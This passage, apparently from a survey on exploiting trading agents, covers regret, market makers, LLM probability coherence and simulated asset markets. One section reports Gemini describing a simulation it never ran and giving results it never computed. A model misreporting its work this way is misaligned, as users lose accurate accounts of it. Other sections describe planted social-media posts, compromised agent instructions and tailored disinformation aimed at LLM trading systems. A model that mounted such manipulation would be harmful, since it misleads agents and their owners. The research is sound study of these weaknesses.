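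The learner has almost no ordinary regret, because playing Mid throughout would have earned 50 × (−1) + 50 × 1 = 0. Its swap regret is nearly 50, because it would have gained 1 by playing Mid in each round where it played Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that a rival can't beat the benchmark by any lasting amount per round if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Across all the rounds in which the learner made a particular choice, the rival played some mixture of moves. The learner's choice must be close to the best reply to that mixture, because otherwise swapping it for another would have gained the learner a lot. So the rival earned roughly what it would have earned by announcing the mixture in advance, which is at most the benchmark. The same holds for every choice the learner makes, and therefore for the whole game.

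Standard methods can convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with this stronger guarantee. Braverman and colleagues use a similar principle for buyers. The program that values the item at 0.50 also checks how it would have done by bidding as if the value were 0.25. With those bids, it would have stopped after round 8 and kept 2.00. If every buyer makes such checks, the seller can't earn noticeably more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

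A learner with only two options and no ordinary regret already has the stronger guarantee. The benchmark also holds against any no-regret learner when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in a bet between two parties who care only about money. A no-regret agent that can decline such bets could have earned zero by declining them all, so its average loss per round must shrink to zero. The seller took the programs' share of the gains from trade, but a simple bet produces no such gains. Total losses that grow slowly still matter where wealth compounds and regret determines which agents survive.

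The rival needs to know the learner's payoffs and that the learner chooses actions by their average past payoffs, but not which algorithm the learner uses. If the rival doesn't know the payoffs, it has to experiment, and the learner may respond to those experiments. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that set a regret budget and, within it, act against a rival's exploration.

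### The order in which traders arrive

Prices can mislead even if every trade reflects an honest belief. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm modeled traders who each make whatever trade looks best at the current price, without planning ahead. They showed that the order in which these traders meet an automated market maker can move the final price to an arbitrary value.

The order in which traders arrive can matter a lot with Hanson's market maker. Suppose b = 100 and the price starts at 0.50. Ten optimists think a drug has a 0.8 probability of approval, and ten pessimists think it has a 0.3 probability. Each has 10 to spend and visits once, buying the contract they think is underpriced until the price matches their belief or their money runs out.

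| Order of arrival | Final price of approval |
|---|---|
| Ten optimists, then ten pessimists | 0.30 |
| Five pessimists, ten optimists, five pessimists | 0.45 |
| Ten pessimists, then ten optimists | 0.74 |

In the last case, the first six pessimists bring the price down to 0.30 and the other four see no reason to trade. Those four never put their money into the market, so less money is bet against the optimists. An agent that treats a price of 0.74 as the combined opinion of 20 people would be badly wrong, because the same people could have produced a price of 0.30.

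A manipulator who can decide which group hears about the market first can distort the price without trading. The distortion may not last, because the market maker pays anyone who can correct it. A trader who knew the true probability was 0.45 could spend about 50 to bring the price down from 0.74, and would expect a profit of about 19. The distortion persists only if nobody with that knowledge and money arrives later. If traders arrive in random order, the final price still depends partly on luck, but nobody controls it.

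### Planted news and language-model traders

Trading systems built on large language models also read news and social media, where a rival can plant evidence without placing any orders. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) tests systems in which analyst agents read such material and a coordinator combines their views. The attacker can affect the system only through a limited number of plausible social-media posts, written by a language model. The researchers compare trading with and without the planted posts and track how far the beliefs of the analysts and the coordinator shift.

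Even simple attacks sharply reduced the systems' Sharpe ratios, a standard measure of return relative to risk. Some arrangements of agents and some instructions to the coordinator reduced the effect of the same number of planted posts. The tests replay historical market data, so they show that the systems traded worse, but not how much a rival could have earned by trading against them. A real attacker would also have to know which way the posts would push the system and take a position before it reacted.

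*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) distinguishes this kind of attacker from one who can alter the instructions of an agent inside the system. The first needs only to publish something the system will read, while the second needs an insider or a compromised component. The tested system includes one agent that argues for buying, another that argues against it, and a team that limits risk. The study measures an attack's effect by comparing the system's daily decision to buy, sell or hold under attack with its decision on clean data.

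Language-model agents may resist lies that they can check. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) sets hostile agents against honest ones in a simulated marketplace, with all of them running on the same model, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers rewrote the hostile agents' instructions over six versions. General disinformation did little, because the honest agents trusted a public ledger of trades over unverified claims. In later versions, the hostile agents built their lies around real ledger entries, aimed them at the best-connected traders and told different lies to the two sides of a trading relationship. In the most effective attack, they also sent large sham trade proposals to waste the honest agents' production and fill their context windows. This attack reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%.

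## How well language models handle probabilities

An attacker who plants posts for a language-model trader to read has to guess how far they will move its forecasts. Researchers can measure this by asking a model for probabilities and comparing its answers with one another, with Bayes' rule and with what later happened. Recent models apply Bayes' rule almost exactly if they have all the numbers and can write out their reasoning or run code. They still give inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions separately, and their forecasts of real events have been overconfident in some tests and underconfident in others.

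A large language model is a program trained to continue text, so the probability it gives is a number it writes in reply to a question. Andrews and Sarkar point out that this number may not correspond to a belief in any deeper sense. That doesn't matter to a rival if an agent trades at a price set by the number.

### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar used their arbitrage profit measure to compare 15 models, asking them 365,100 questions in total. They picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 cases. In each case, they gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. They then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a certain range.

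There are four basic ranges: below −1 standard deviation, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Each question covers one range or a combination of them, such as "between −1 and 1". Of the 16 possible combinations, 14 are used as events, leaving out the empty one and the one that covers everything. The model answers each question in a separate session and can't see its other answers, as happens when different users question the same system. A linear program then finds the best guaranteed bets against all 14 answers. The earlier example of a share, where bets on three events guaranteed about 0.011, comes from a set of answers that Andrews and Sarkar describe as particularly incoherent.

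The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a $1 contract, a profit of 0.002 is a fifth of a cent, which is less than almost any trading cost. A profit of 0.199 is about 20 cents, and means at least one of the model's probabilities would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. These profits only measure incoherence, because nobody could trade at the probabilities the models gave.

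The models' accuracy varied much less. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. However, Andrews and Sarkar could statistically distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by arbitrage profit but only 32 by Brier score. Two models that look equally accurate can therefore differ greatly in how much profit a rival could guarantee against them.

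Newer models weren't necessarily more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, allowed the least arbitrage profit in a group that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Early trials on other data had suggested that it was unusually coherent, so Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their further experiments. They haven't shown that the ranking would stay the same with different wording.

### How the question is asked

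Questions that combine events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. For example, the probability that stock A falls below −1 should equal the sum of the probabilities that A does so while stock B lands in each of its four possible ranges. Adding these joint questions to the questions about single stocks raised a bettor's arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

A bettor can profit more from longer lists, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Each list had four single events and four joint ones. When the joint events added up to one of the single events, the profit was about 0.001 higher than when they were scattered across different ranges. The difference was about 0.002 for events on two different days. The extra incoherence therefore comes partly from the logical links between events, not just from the number of questions.

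Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note saying the person felt optimistic about the stock and one saying they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. This may be because the model moves its answers towards 70% for both an event and its opposite, so the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. A rival who can send messages to a trading agent could add such remarks for free.

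Incoherence also rose when the prompt included certain relevant information, either a news headline about the company or instructions for estimating the probabilities from past returns. It fell when the prompt included the frequency of past returns in each range.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence shrank to about the size of a rounding error. Averaging repeated answers helped much less, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts. The model's contradictions are therefore mostly systematic, so a rival who finds one can expect to find it again.

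In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference with questions about politics, business and war. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of related questions. Each set covered an event and its opposite, two wordings of the same event, or a series of thresholds. The table shows some of the answers Gemini gave in separate chats, and the profit a rival could guarantee by trading one contract on each question.

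| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% | 0.23 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | At least 75% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Nvidia's share price closes below $150 in 2026 | 80% | Below $140 | 90% | 0.10 |
| At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% | 0.07 |

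In the second row, the rival buys the 70% contract from the model at 0.60 and sells the model the 75% contract at 0.80. If Russia controls at least 75%, both contracts pay and the payouts cancel out. If it controls between 70% and 75%, only the 70% contract pays, and the rival earns an extra 1.

In separate chats, most models contradicted themselves in more than half of the sets of each type. This rate overstates the problem somewhat, because Filbry and colleagues count a contradiction of one percentage point the same as one of 20. They also sampled answers with some randomness, so a model could give different answers to the same question asked twice. And some of the questions they treat as equivalent aren't quite. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

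Within a single chat, the share of sets with a contradiction fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma's answers contradicted each other in only one of the 30 sets. The models had their earlier answers in context, so they could get the probability of an event's opposite by subtracting the first answer from 1. This makes the two answers coherent even if the first is badly wrong. A trading firm gets this benefit only if one conversation handles all the related contracts. If it runs a separate copy of the model for each market, a rival can trade with all the copies and profit from any contradictions between their prices.

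### Calculating a posterior

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with worlds of invented proteins, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The prompt gives the model everything it needs to calculate the correct posterior, namely the prior probability of each protein class, the statistics of each class and the results of experiments.

In a small example, four protein classes are equally likely, and an experiment measures one property of the protein as −1.47. This result is about 29 times as likely for a class called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and almost impossible for the other two. The correct posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. When Gemma 4 31B had to answer immediately, it gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favored the right class, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. In the market of Easley and colleagues, an agent that divided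 its money according to those probabilities would typically lose about a quarter of its wealth relative to a correct rival in a single round. When Gemma could write out its reasoning first, it gave the correct posterior.

The full test had eight classes, up to six experiments and 40 runs, and the model chose which experiments to do. None of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately. By the end, each gave the true class a probability that averaged more than 30 percentage points below a Bayesian program's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The errors reasoning models still made were mostly arithmetic mistakes or calculations they ran out of room to finish.

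However, reasoning takes time. Models that had already found the correct posterior kept rechecking it for thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which they write). An agent trying to trade on news before its rivals may have to answer without reasoning, in which case it makes the same errors again.

A harder version has no exact formula for the posterior, so the solver must estimate it by simulating many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem.

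| Protein class | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified simulation as the right method but had no way to run one. It described a simulation anyway and reported results it had never computed. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it argued from the average properties of each class and ruled out two classes that together had a probability of 0.42. This mistake is particularly serious because later evidence can't raise a probability of zero. When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came within 0.015 of every correct value. Another reasoning model, Gemma,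 recognised that it couldn't run code and made a rough calculation instead of inventing results.

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The game provides no correct posterior to compare against, so they tested whether a model's probabilities for the animals followed from its own judgements of how likely each answer would be. Without reasoning, the models soon diverged from Bayes' rule, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

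Some earlier systems used the model only for these small judgements and did the rest of the calculation with an ordinary program. When Filbry and colleagues tried one such system with three recent reasoning models, it didn't consistently identify more animals than giving the model a single prompt for the whole task.

### Evidence without numbers

The protein test gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis, but news rarely does. A trader who reads that a drug company's chief scientist has resigned must first judge how much more likely the resignation would be if the regulator were about to refuse approval than if it were about to grant it. Applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't help much if that judgement is wrong.

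*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests models on scientific hypotheses with known outcomes. Every model gave the true answer a higher probability after 16 pieces of evidence than at the start, and the gain was statistically clear in 19 of 21 combinations of model and field. But the model that changed its probabilities the most, a version of Qwen3 without reasoning, had the worst Brier score. It may have been overreacting, although large changes can also be a correct response to strong evidence.

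Models may also react more to bad news than to good. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated the risk that a patient would need ventilation. Signs that the patient was getting worse moved their estimates more than matched signs of improvement. The average difference was about 5 percentage points for subtle evidence, 12 for moderate and 20 for strong. For moderate and strong evidence, an imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for how far each estimate could rise or fall.

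If good and bad news of equal strength were equally likely, a trading agent with the same habit would tend to raise its estimated probability of a bad outcome, whereas a Bayesian's estimate would stay the same on average. A rival could buy contracts on the bad outcome from the agent before the news and sell them back afterwards at a higher average price. But the study covers medical judgements and doesn't test whether models show the same imbalance when they set prices.

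Poker is a more competitive test because an opponent's bets are evidence about their cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about opponents' hands from Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024. They compared these beliefs with the probabilities implied by the cards alone and with a Bayesian posterior that also used the opponent's actions.

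The model's updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% instead of the correct 66%. An agent that underestimates the chance of a weak hand by this much would probably be easy to bluff, although Ilanyan and Jain measured the model's beliefs, not its winnings. The result is weak evidence about current models because Llama-3.1-70B has no built-in reasoning mode, and reasoning made a large difference in the protein test.

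A model's final answer can also look good after a series of bad updates. *BayesBench* (2026) compares models' beliefs with Bayesian ones after each message in a conversation, and finds errors that may not show in the accuracy of the last answer. These errors matter in a market because a rival can trade after any message.

### Forecasts of real events

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested calibration by asking five models about 300 events traded on Kalshi. All resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. When the models were more than 90% confident, between 15% and 32% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model.

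Nel reports a much larger error for GPT-5.2. The model gave 104 events a probability above 90%, and only 34% of them happened. But the prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead. It answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. This misreading would have inflated the error, because a confident "no" would be counted as a confident "yes". Judged by its yes-or-no answers, GPT-5.2 was wrong about 28% of the time when its confidence was over 90%, which is still clear overconfidence.

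Three of the other models show a milder form of the same mismatch. This weakens Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsens calibration, which is based mainly on GPT-5.2's score.

Claude Opus 4.5's answers and probabilities mostly agree, so its results are easier to trust. Its forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave less than 10% had an average forecast of 5% but happened 19% of the time, and events it gave more than 90% had an average forecast of 95% but happened 70% of the time. If it had traded at those probabilities, a rival could have bought contracts worth 0.19 from it for 0.05 and sold it contracts worth 0.70 for 0.95. These two groups contain only 36 and 20 events, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Its overall Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every event the average probability of 40%.

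In a larger test, models also had only a modest advantage over the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without web search. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the average frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216.

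Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 didn't beat Sonnet 4.5, even though its training data run to January 2026 and may have included some of the outcomes. All four models are now several versions old. Li and colleagues didn't compare the forecasts with Polymarket's prices, so their results can't show how much a rival would have won by trading against the models.

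Models that can search the web stay much closer to the market. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. The models' probabilities of a win for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by bookmakers' odds, and no model had a better Brier score than the market.

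All four models were underconfident. The results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. But favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Teams that the odds gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time, so the bookmakers looked underconfident too. With only 104 matches, luck could explain much of this. Ding and colleagues also found that good probabilities didn't guarantee profitable bets. Claude lost 18% of the virtual money it staked, mostly by betting against the favourites.

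*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) finds no consistent bias in football forecast probabilities averaged across seven model versions. Averaging can hide overconfidence, because one model's extreme forecast partly cancels another's. The models' confidence ratings were still informative. The result to which a model gave the highest probability happened in 73% of matches in the group with the highest confidence ratings and in 50% of those in the group with the lowest.

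A rival trader can't assume that every confident forecast from a language model is too extreme. The rival needs a record of how that particular model has done on similar questions with the same access to information. It will also win little from an agent that mostly repeats the market price, although such an agent has little to gain from trading either.

### Forecasts of the model's own success

Models can be far more overconfident about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open mathematical problems, estimated its chance of solving each one and then tried them. Across 87 problems, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

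An agent like this would be a poor judge of which contracts to bid for. Suppose a client pays 100 for a solved problem and nothing for a failed attempt, and each attempt costs the agent 50. Based on its average estimate, the agent expects to gain about 12 per attempt, but it loses about 40. Its estimates were better at ranking the problems. About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. An agent with a long enough record of its results could keep that ranking and lower all the estimates before it bids.

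## Simulated asset markets with language-model traders

A model that overrates its abilities loses money only once it bids for work. Tests of a model's stated beliefs don't show whether it would trade on them, whether the market price would protect it from its mistake, or who would end up with the money. Researchers can answer all three questions with a simulated market, because they can record every forecast, order and account balance. Most have so far concentrated on forecasts and prices and reported much less about balances.

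### What would show exploitation

To show that an agent loses money to its rivals because it updates its beliefs badly, a researcher has to run the same market twice, changing only that agent's updating rule, and measure how much money moves to the rivals. Replacing the agent with a different model doesn't isolate the cause, because the two models may also differ in arithmetic, caution or how often they trade. Changing every agent at once leaves no unchanged rivals whose gains can be measured.

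A wrong price doesn't prove exploitation either. Suppose 20 copies of one model trade a share among themselves at twice its value. Every purchase by one copy is a sale by another, so the group ends up with the same total cash and shares as it would have at the correct price. Some copies may have gained at the expense of others, but finding out requires comparing their account balances.

### A share worth 14

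In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published an experiment in which people traded a share whose value they could calculate. Prices still rose far above that value and then crashed. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of this experiment with language models as the traders. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every round, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back all shares at 14 each. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share is always worth 14. An agent that buys a share for 20 with ten dividends still to come, and holds it to the end, finishes with about 10 units less on average than if it had kept the cash, and the seller gains the same amount.

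The agents submit their orders simultaneously, and all trades happen at the price at which the most shares can change hands. Agents also forecast prices and write notes for themselves to read in the next round. Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. They then ran three mixed markets, each with four copies of every model.

For each model, the table shows the typical distance of prices from 14 (the root-mean-square error) when the model traded only with copies of itself, and its earnings in the mixed markets. The last column compares those earnings with the average for all six models. An agent that never traded would have earned that average, because all agents started with the same holdings and trading only moves wealth between them.

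| Model | Typical price error among copies | Final portfolio in mixed markets | Gain or loss from trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 689.56 | +10.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 688.49 | +9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 680.36 | +1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 674.42 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 671.36 | −7.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 668.51 | −10.3 |

A model's mistakes when trading among its own copies were a poor guide to whether it would lose money to other models. GPT-4o kept prices close to 14 among its own copies, and its forecasts of the current round's price were off by only 0.04 on average, but it lost money to the other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 among its own copies, which Henning and colleagues class as erratic, but it came second against the other models.

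These are real transfers of money, but the models differ in many ways besides updating, so the experiment meets only half of the standard. The transfers are also small, at most about 1.6% of the final portfolio, and they come from three runs. The four copies of a model in each run faced the same prices and dividends, so they aren't 12 independent tests.

The agents also had a much stronger incentive to forecast well than to trade well. Each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price earned a bonus of 5. An agent could earn up to 515 from the 103 forecasts that came due before the end, while the most successful model gained about 11 from trading.

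### Agents that follow the trend

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the same market, with 20 rounds and 14 models, and asked whether agents expect recent price changes to continue. If the price had just risen by 10%, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 4 percentage points, after adjustments for the agent, round and simulation. Agents also responded to the two price changes before that, but gave little weight to older ones.

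This pattern isn't necessarily overreaction, even though the share is always worth 14, because the agents were forecasting the price, and prices in these markets often kept rising for a while before they fell back. The regressions compare forecasts with past prices, not with the prices that followed, so they can't show whether the agents moved their beliefs too far. The evidence also comes mainly from models that produce bubbles, because when the price stays at 14, there is little price movement for a model to respond to.

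The agents acted on their forecasts. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to be net buyers when their forecast of the current round's return was 10 percentage points higher. Ouyang and Sui call this link remarkably tight compared with the weak link found among human investors, but those investors were managing real portfolios and had other reasons not to trade.

They also report a disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have gained in value and keeping those that have lost. Agents were 1.6 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price, depending on what the regression adjusted for. But the researchers counted the four free shares as bought at 14, their true value. For an agent that had bought no others, a gain therefore meant that the price was above the true value, and selling was the right decision.

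Mispricing varied widely between models. Six of the 14 models kept the price within about 0.6 of the true value, while prices in markets with only Llama 3.1 70B or only GPT-4o Mini were typically off by more than 10. In markets split equally between two models, the typical error fell from 10.3 to 7.3 for GPT-4o Mini, but only from 10.7 to 10.0 for Llama 3.1.

A rival could have made money in such a market by selling its four shares at 25 halfway through and keeping the cash. It would have finished about 75 units ahead of an agent that never traded, which ends with about 414 on average. It couldn't have sold more, because the rules forbid selling borrowed shares. Ouyang and Sui didn't test such a rival, and they don't report which model earned more in the mixed markets.

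How much portfolio values varied between agents had little to do with the size of the bubble. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both produced typical price errors of about 5, but the standard deviation of portfolio values was 8 for GPT-4o and 19 for Claude. Llama 3.1 had the largest price errors, yet its standard deviation was under 6. If all the agents overvalue a share equally, they have little reason to trade it, so little money moves between them.

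### Changing the instructions

Ouyang and Sui used another model to score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for 20 kinds of reasoning. The score for expecting to resell to a later buyer was about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Many agents apparently knew that the share was overpriced but bought it anyway, betting on what other traders would do.

The researchers then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each kind of reasoning. They call the results scores, but the numbers are between 14 and 23, so they are almost certainly average prices. If so, the average price was 17.0 without extra instructions, 22.3 when agents were encouraged to follow price trends and 15.4 when they were discouraged from it. The average fell to 14.7 when agents were told to rely on the share's value instead of past prices.

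This is good evidence that how agents reason affects the price. However, every agent received the same instruction, so the experiment can't show how much a trend follower loses to rivals who don't follow trends. Measuring that loss would require giving the instruction to only one agent out of 20, keeping the dividends the same, and comparing the final balances.

### Why the results disagree

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models mostly price the share near its fundamental value, while Ouyang and Sui emphasise bubbles. They disagree partly because they compare the models with different things. Henning and colleagues also ran 19 markets with people, in which the average price was typically about 21 away from fundamental value. Even Llama 3.1's error of 10.7 is moderate by that standard.

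The rest is harder to explain, because two models appear in both experiments. GPT-4o's typical error was 0.9 in one and 5.3 in the other, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.7 and 4.3. The prompts don't obviously explain the difference. Ouyang and Sui told agents that the share was always worth exactly 14, which should have made bubbles less likely. Henning and colleagues gave the buyback price and warned that shares bought for more might lose money near the end, but left the agents to work out the value.

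Chance may have played a large part. Henning and colleagues ran three mixed markets with the same models and instructions, and only one produced a clear bubble. Three markets per model are too few to show how a model usually behaves. The two teams may also have used different releases of the same models.

Newer models weren't consistently better. Llama 3.3's typical error was 0.2, against 10.7 for Llama 3.1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would trade.

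### Agents told what to believe

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2024) built a market with a full order book and gave copies of GPT-4o different roles. The share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 2.40 with equal probability, and the interest rate is 5%, so the share is worth 28. Optimistic agents are told that the higher dividend has an 80% to 90% chance, which would make the share worth 40 to 44. An optimist who buys at 40 loses about 12 per share to the seller on average.

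Giving one type of agent a false belief in a market of otherwise identical models nearly meets the standard, but a fixed belief isn't an updating rule. Lopez-Lira concludes that agents follow their instructions even when this loses them money. The claim is plausible, but he doesn't report how much any type of agent lost or who gained the money.

He reports prices from markets with two optimists, two market makers, two speculators and two agents with no special role. When trading began at 14, the price rose towards 28. When it began at 56, the price stayed well above 28 for all 15 rounds. This result may not be stable, because an example prompt in the same paper comes from a market that opened at 56 and traded at 28 in the next round.

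These markets have no final buyback, and the simulation values shares at the last market price. Optimists who had overpaid would therefore look rich while the price stayed high. A study of exploitation would have to value the shares at 28, or wait until the price fell.

### Ignoring other people's trades

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, come closest to measuring what an updating mistake costs. They repeated, with language models, an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. A market maker sets the price by Bayesian updating from the trades alone.

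In one version, everybody knows that the traders have private information, so the price fully reflects earlier trades and traders should simply follow their own signals. In the other, there is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value from 50. If there has been no event, all trades are random. Traders who receive signals know that an event has happened, but the market maker doesn't, so the price moves too slowly. Traders can therefore profit from herding, which means following earlier trades even against their own signals.

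In one case, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and done nothing once. For an informed trader, each purchase multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.26, so three net purchases take even odds to about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal reduces the odds to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth 83. The market maker multiplies the odds by only 1.17 for each purchase and sets the price at 62, so the trader should buy whatever the signal.

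Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades. It valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so after a bad signal it would have sold at 62, expecting to gain 32 but losing 21 on average. On average, the four models tested followed their own signals 97% of the time in this version and never herded, although herding would have been more profitable in 37% of cases. The human professionals followed their signals 51% of the time.

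Hansen and Lee then gave the agents extra guidance on making the most profitable decision. The table shows the average expected profit per decision.

| Version | Original instructions | Guidance on profitable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Price fully reflects earlier trades | 2.57 | 2.72 |
| Price moves too slowly | 3.80 | 14.95 |

The market maker gains whatever traders lose, so in the second version it gained about 11 per decision from the unguided agents. In the first version, the same habit of ignoring earlier trades lost agents almost nothing, because the price already reflected those trades. An agent with this flaw is therefore fairly safe if someone who updates well sets the price.

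Even this evidence falls short of the standard. All the agents received the guidance together, which changed the sequence of trades that later agents saw, so some of the difference may come from different prices. The guidance may also have changed more than how the agents updated their beliefs. The unguided agents still made a profit on average, so their mistake mainly reduced what they earned from their private information.

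Hansen and Lee also found that irrelevant colour labels could cause serious errors. When green meant good news and red meant bad, agents followed their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the rate fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents would have sold on good news and bought on bad. A rival who can influence how an agent receives its news might profit from this without knowing anything about the asset.

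### Agents that all do the same thing

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with language models in a game where investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund. Q-learning is an algorithm that learns by trial and error what each action usually earns. The Q-learning agents all withdrew even when the fund was sound. The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, in which a learner stops trying an action after a few bad results and so never finds out that it usually works out well. The language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but behaved unpredictably when the fund's condition was middling.

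This comparison holds the game constant and changes how the agents decide, but it measures withdrawals rather than gains and losses. *Project Logos* (2026) will probably also hold the game constant and measure something other than gains and losses. In this project, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulated market to compare language-model portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and to learn what makes the agents act alike. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had published no results.

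Agents that act alike could be easier to exploit, since a rival who learns how one copy responds can trade against all of them. The simulated markets of identical copies can't test this because they include no other kind of trader.

### Real money and short records

Some agents have begun to trade in real markets. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes a deal in which agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated the price of US Treasury securities, and people approved the result. Agents may already trade without supervision on prediction markets. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience, describes a system that uses a language model to estimate probabilities and places bets on Polymarket and Kalshi by itself. The article doesn't report the system's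 winnings or losses.

The same commentary repeats a report that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots. This is weak evidence that language models trade well, because a bot may be a simple program that is faster than its rivals, and the list leaves out the bots that lost. If 1,000 agents with no skill each bought 100 contracts correctly priced at 0.50, the luckiest would typically gain about 32% on its stake.

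An agent with some skill can also lose money by chance. If it buys contracts at 0.50 that are worth 0.55, it has about a one in seven chance of being behind after 100 independent bets. Its expected profit reaches twice the standard deviation only after about 400 such bets. One election or match can decide dozens of contracts, so many real bets aren't independent, and the record may need to be longer still. Claude's 18% loss on the World Cup, over 104 matches at most, doesn't prove that it would lose money on the next tournament.

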